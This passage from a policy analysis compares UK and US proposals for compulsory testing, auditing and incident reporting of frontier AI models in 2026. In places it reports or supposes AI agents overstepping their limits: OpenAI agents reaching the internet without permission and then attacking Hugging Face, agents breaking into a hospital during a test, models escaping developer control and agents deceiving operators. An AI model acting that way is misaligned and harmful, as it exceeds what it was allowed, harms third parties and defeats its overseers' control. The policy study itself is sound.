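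Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, said the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government's difficulty seems to have been partly internal. Four days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. After the October hearing, Byrne complained that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

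Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The announcement did not mention an AI bill or a new regulator. Byrne's committee also wants an international agreement but insists that negotiations must not delay protections at home.

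The government does promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Ministers were considering how to include AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that a reporting duty might apply only to victims. In that case, if an AI company's agents broke into a British hospital during an internal test, the hospital would have to report the attack but the company might not.

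Some members of Parliament have introduced their own bills. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI development. Such bills rarely become law without government support. The government does not appear to have replied to the committee's report by early December. A reply would normally be due within two months of publication, by mid-January 2027.

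## American bills that would require government testing

Members of Congress proposed compulsory reviews of AI models two years before the British committee did. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a Senate bill, never enacted, that would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the release of models that posed a risk to national security.

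The 2026 proposals differ mainly in what they would examine. The American AI Security Act would have government experts test the model, while the FRONTIER Act would have private auditors inspect the company's records. The FRONTIER Act therefore comes much closer to checking compliance, although it requires no government test.

### A review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require much of what developers can now do voluntarily under Executive Order 14409. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA. A developer would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would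 also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the executive order's benchmark covers only hacking. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

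In September, when Gottheimer announced the bill, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would have "full access". Depending on the regulations, this could mean anything from access to a version of a model without safeguards to access to its weights.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft they published in June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos motivated her to support that draft.

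The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Violating that framework, which is now at most a broken promise, would become unlawful. The duty would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

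A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The frameworks would have to cover subjects including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal governance. Developers would also have to describe how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but the bill itself does not require them to promise to hold back a dangerous model.

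The developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and records, which could include the test logs and dated approvals that government testers have lacked. The auditor's report would have to describe any material deviation, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, but it would still choose the auditor.

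The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, this verifier would report on whether the framework and the company's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

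The bill's standard is loose, however. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected very large economic benefits could accept a very large risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed the verifier model, says verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable mainly through the threat of losing their licence. It protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

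Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had happened. These incidents include "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI might have had to report it before the end of the month, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

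### Senator Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October, but it has no legislative text yet. Under her proposal, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would "continuously" check the models against them. Independent auditors would confirm compliance with the federal standards, which may differ from what a developer promised in its own framework.

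Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

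The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | What they may demand | Model or adherence to the framework | What follows a failure |
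|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The model, with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | The model | Release generally waits until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the developer | Records, staff, systems and unredacted documents | Adherence; for the largest developers, also whether the framework is adequate | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
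| Cantwell's framework | Government and private testers; independent auditors | Undecided | The model, and adherence to federal standards | Undecided; possibly civil or criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews of the developer and its models; details not public | Both the model and the developer, though how far the framework counts is not public | The department can ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of mass harm |

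### A skipped test on a harmless model

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to run a biology test on the final version of every model. The team is behind schedule and skips the test. The model would not in fact help anyone make a weapon.

Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA the model and a list of its safety tests. The agency's experts test the model's knowledge of biology, find nothing dangerous and recommend no safeguards. A careful reviewer might compare the list with the published framework and notice the missing test. The NSA could then recommend that the developer run it, and the developer would generally have to do so before release. But the review is meant to find dangerous abilities, so the reviewer might reasonably ignore the gap. The developer releases the model on time, and nobody outside learns that it broke its framework.

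Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that skips a test required by its framework breaks the law, even if the model is harmless. The Act does not stop the release, because the model poses no imminent catastrophic risk. But the developer must publish a report on the model by the day of release, listing the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so a reader who knows the framework could notice that one is missing. If the developer knowingly claims to have run the test, it breaks a separate rule against false statements.

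Otherwise the auditor may find the gap in the test logs months later and then have to judge whether one skipped test is a "material" deviation. If the auditor thinks so, the report must describe it, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. The maximum fine depends on when the violation ended, which is unsettled. It is $1 million if the violation ended on release day, or $200 million if it continued until the developer ran the test 200 days later.

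A developer could avoid all this by removing the test from its framework before the release. The bill allows such changes as long as the framework still meets the government's minimum requirements. It gives the developer 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so the developer could release the model before explaining why it dropped the test. Requiring the justification before the change takes effect would close most of this gap.

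The two bills could work together. If skipping the test had left a dangerous ability undetected, the NSA would have had a good chance of finding it before release, while an annual auditor might not have arrived until afterward.

### CAISI's place in the bills

CAISI's prospects looked much better in June than they did after the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given it a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That annual amount is ten times what Congress gives it now. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would also have certified the organisations that audit developers.

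The July bill would have the new Under Secretary license the verifiers, and it does not mention CAISI. The centre could still work for the Under Secretary, since both would belong to the Commerce Department. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who might therefore be no more independent of the administration than CAISI is today.

MeriTalk's coverage of the American AI Security Act doesn't mention a role for CAISI either. CAISI's experts could help write the regulations, but the NSA would test models for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. CAISI could lose some of its clearest remaining work to an agency that is likely to publish even less.

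Cantwell's framework is more promising for the centre because its parent body, NIST, would set the standards. Cantwell also co-sponsored a bill by Republican senator Todd Young that would write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A July bill text from Warner's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. Several officials, including NIST's director and the Secretary of Commerce, would choose its members.

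### What California's law needs from government

California already has a law, SB-53, that depends on checking companies' claims. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, explains how the state might put the law into practice. It recommends that California strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

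They also identify how detailed frameworks should be as an early choice with lasting effects. Detail matters because a checker can only find a breach of a specific promise. A company that promises "appropriate testing" can defend almost anything it does. If it names the test, the model version and the deadline, a checker with the logs can quickly determine whether it kept its promise.

Incident reports are needed for an equally practical reason. According to California's emergency office, even the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold for a report. The state also has to recruit evaluators from the same small group of people as the companies it checks. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

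The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced much of this system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets of a clause that would bar states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California could then keep developing its own checks, although companies would have to follow two sets of rules.

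### Objections to compulsory review

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework on the grounds that Congress can require reviews much faster than anyone can learn to carry them out. The framework's main requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and that the paper expects will take several years to put in place. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take clients. The annual audit would start sooner, but comparing a test log with a written promise requires less new science than measuring whether a model could escape control.

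The NSA's workload also looks manageable at 30 models a year. It would have two or three under review at a time if each review took 30 days, or about five if each took 60. The number could rise sharply if the regulations defined "substantial modification" broadly, since developers change their models often. If the agency were overstretched, it would miss deadlines, and developers could release models before the government had finished testing them.

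Gottheimer's objection that private testers lack security clearances applies to tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons, but an auditor doesn't need a clearance to read a company's approvals and minutes. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested to Roll Call a similar division, in which national security experts would test for biological or nuclear weapons and outside groups would test whether agents deceive their operators. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work, though the government would still have to share its secrets with the subcontractor.

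Delaying releases would cost companies money and keep useful models from people who defend computer systems. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026, so a full sixty-day review of the first would still have been going on when the second was ready. Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the deadline does limit how long a review could delay a release. A developer could save time by submitting an early checkpoint, but the NSA would then need to repeat some tests on the final version.

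Political abuse of a veto is a more serious danger. The government took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without a formal test, and a president or minister with a grudge could use a safety review in the same way. The FRONTIER Act has protections against this. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days and bear the burden of proof at a hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings, could be challenged in court and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

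But until a final order followed, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a Secretary could impose similar controls for just as long without having to defend them in an ordinary court case. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by requiring a judge's approval first, which suits a company that has been through such a ban but could delay action in a real emergency. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act mentions no appeal against the NSA's recommendations.

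Fathom has the opposite worry, that the government would have to wait too long to act. It wants officials to be able to push companies to close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. A modest power to order a company to run a missing test or repair a safeguard would meet this concern and be harder to abuse than a power to ban a model.

Mandatory testing could make companies less candid with testers, which is also a reason to keep UK AISI separate from a British regulator. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by giving CAISI no part in enforcement. Federal and state attorneys general would sue for fines, and the Secretary of Commerce would issue any suspension. CAISI could therefore keep helping companies under its voluntary agreements, although it is part of the Secretary's department. Auditors would also have a legal right to records, rather than depending on companies'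 goodwill. They could still miss a weakness that engineers know about but never wrote down, so the whistleblower protections in Anthropic's draft would be a useful addition to any of these bills.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

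None of the proposals was close to passing in early December. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said parts of the June package could reach a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would leave stronger state laws in place, widen incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released its full text.

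Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which gives her framework better prospects than it had in October. She would still need Republican votes, because it usually takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill. If President Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, the override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

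Outside audits may have the best chance of attracting that support. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2026, told reporters he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. A compulsory NSA review would be harder for companies to accept, and also for a White House that prefers voluntary rules. The proposal most likely to become law may therefore be one in which private auditors check whether developers follow their safety frameworks and government testing stays voluntary.
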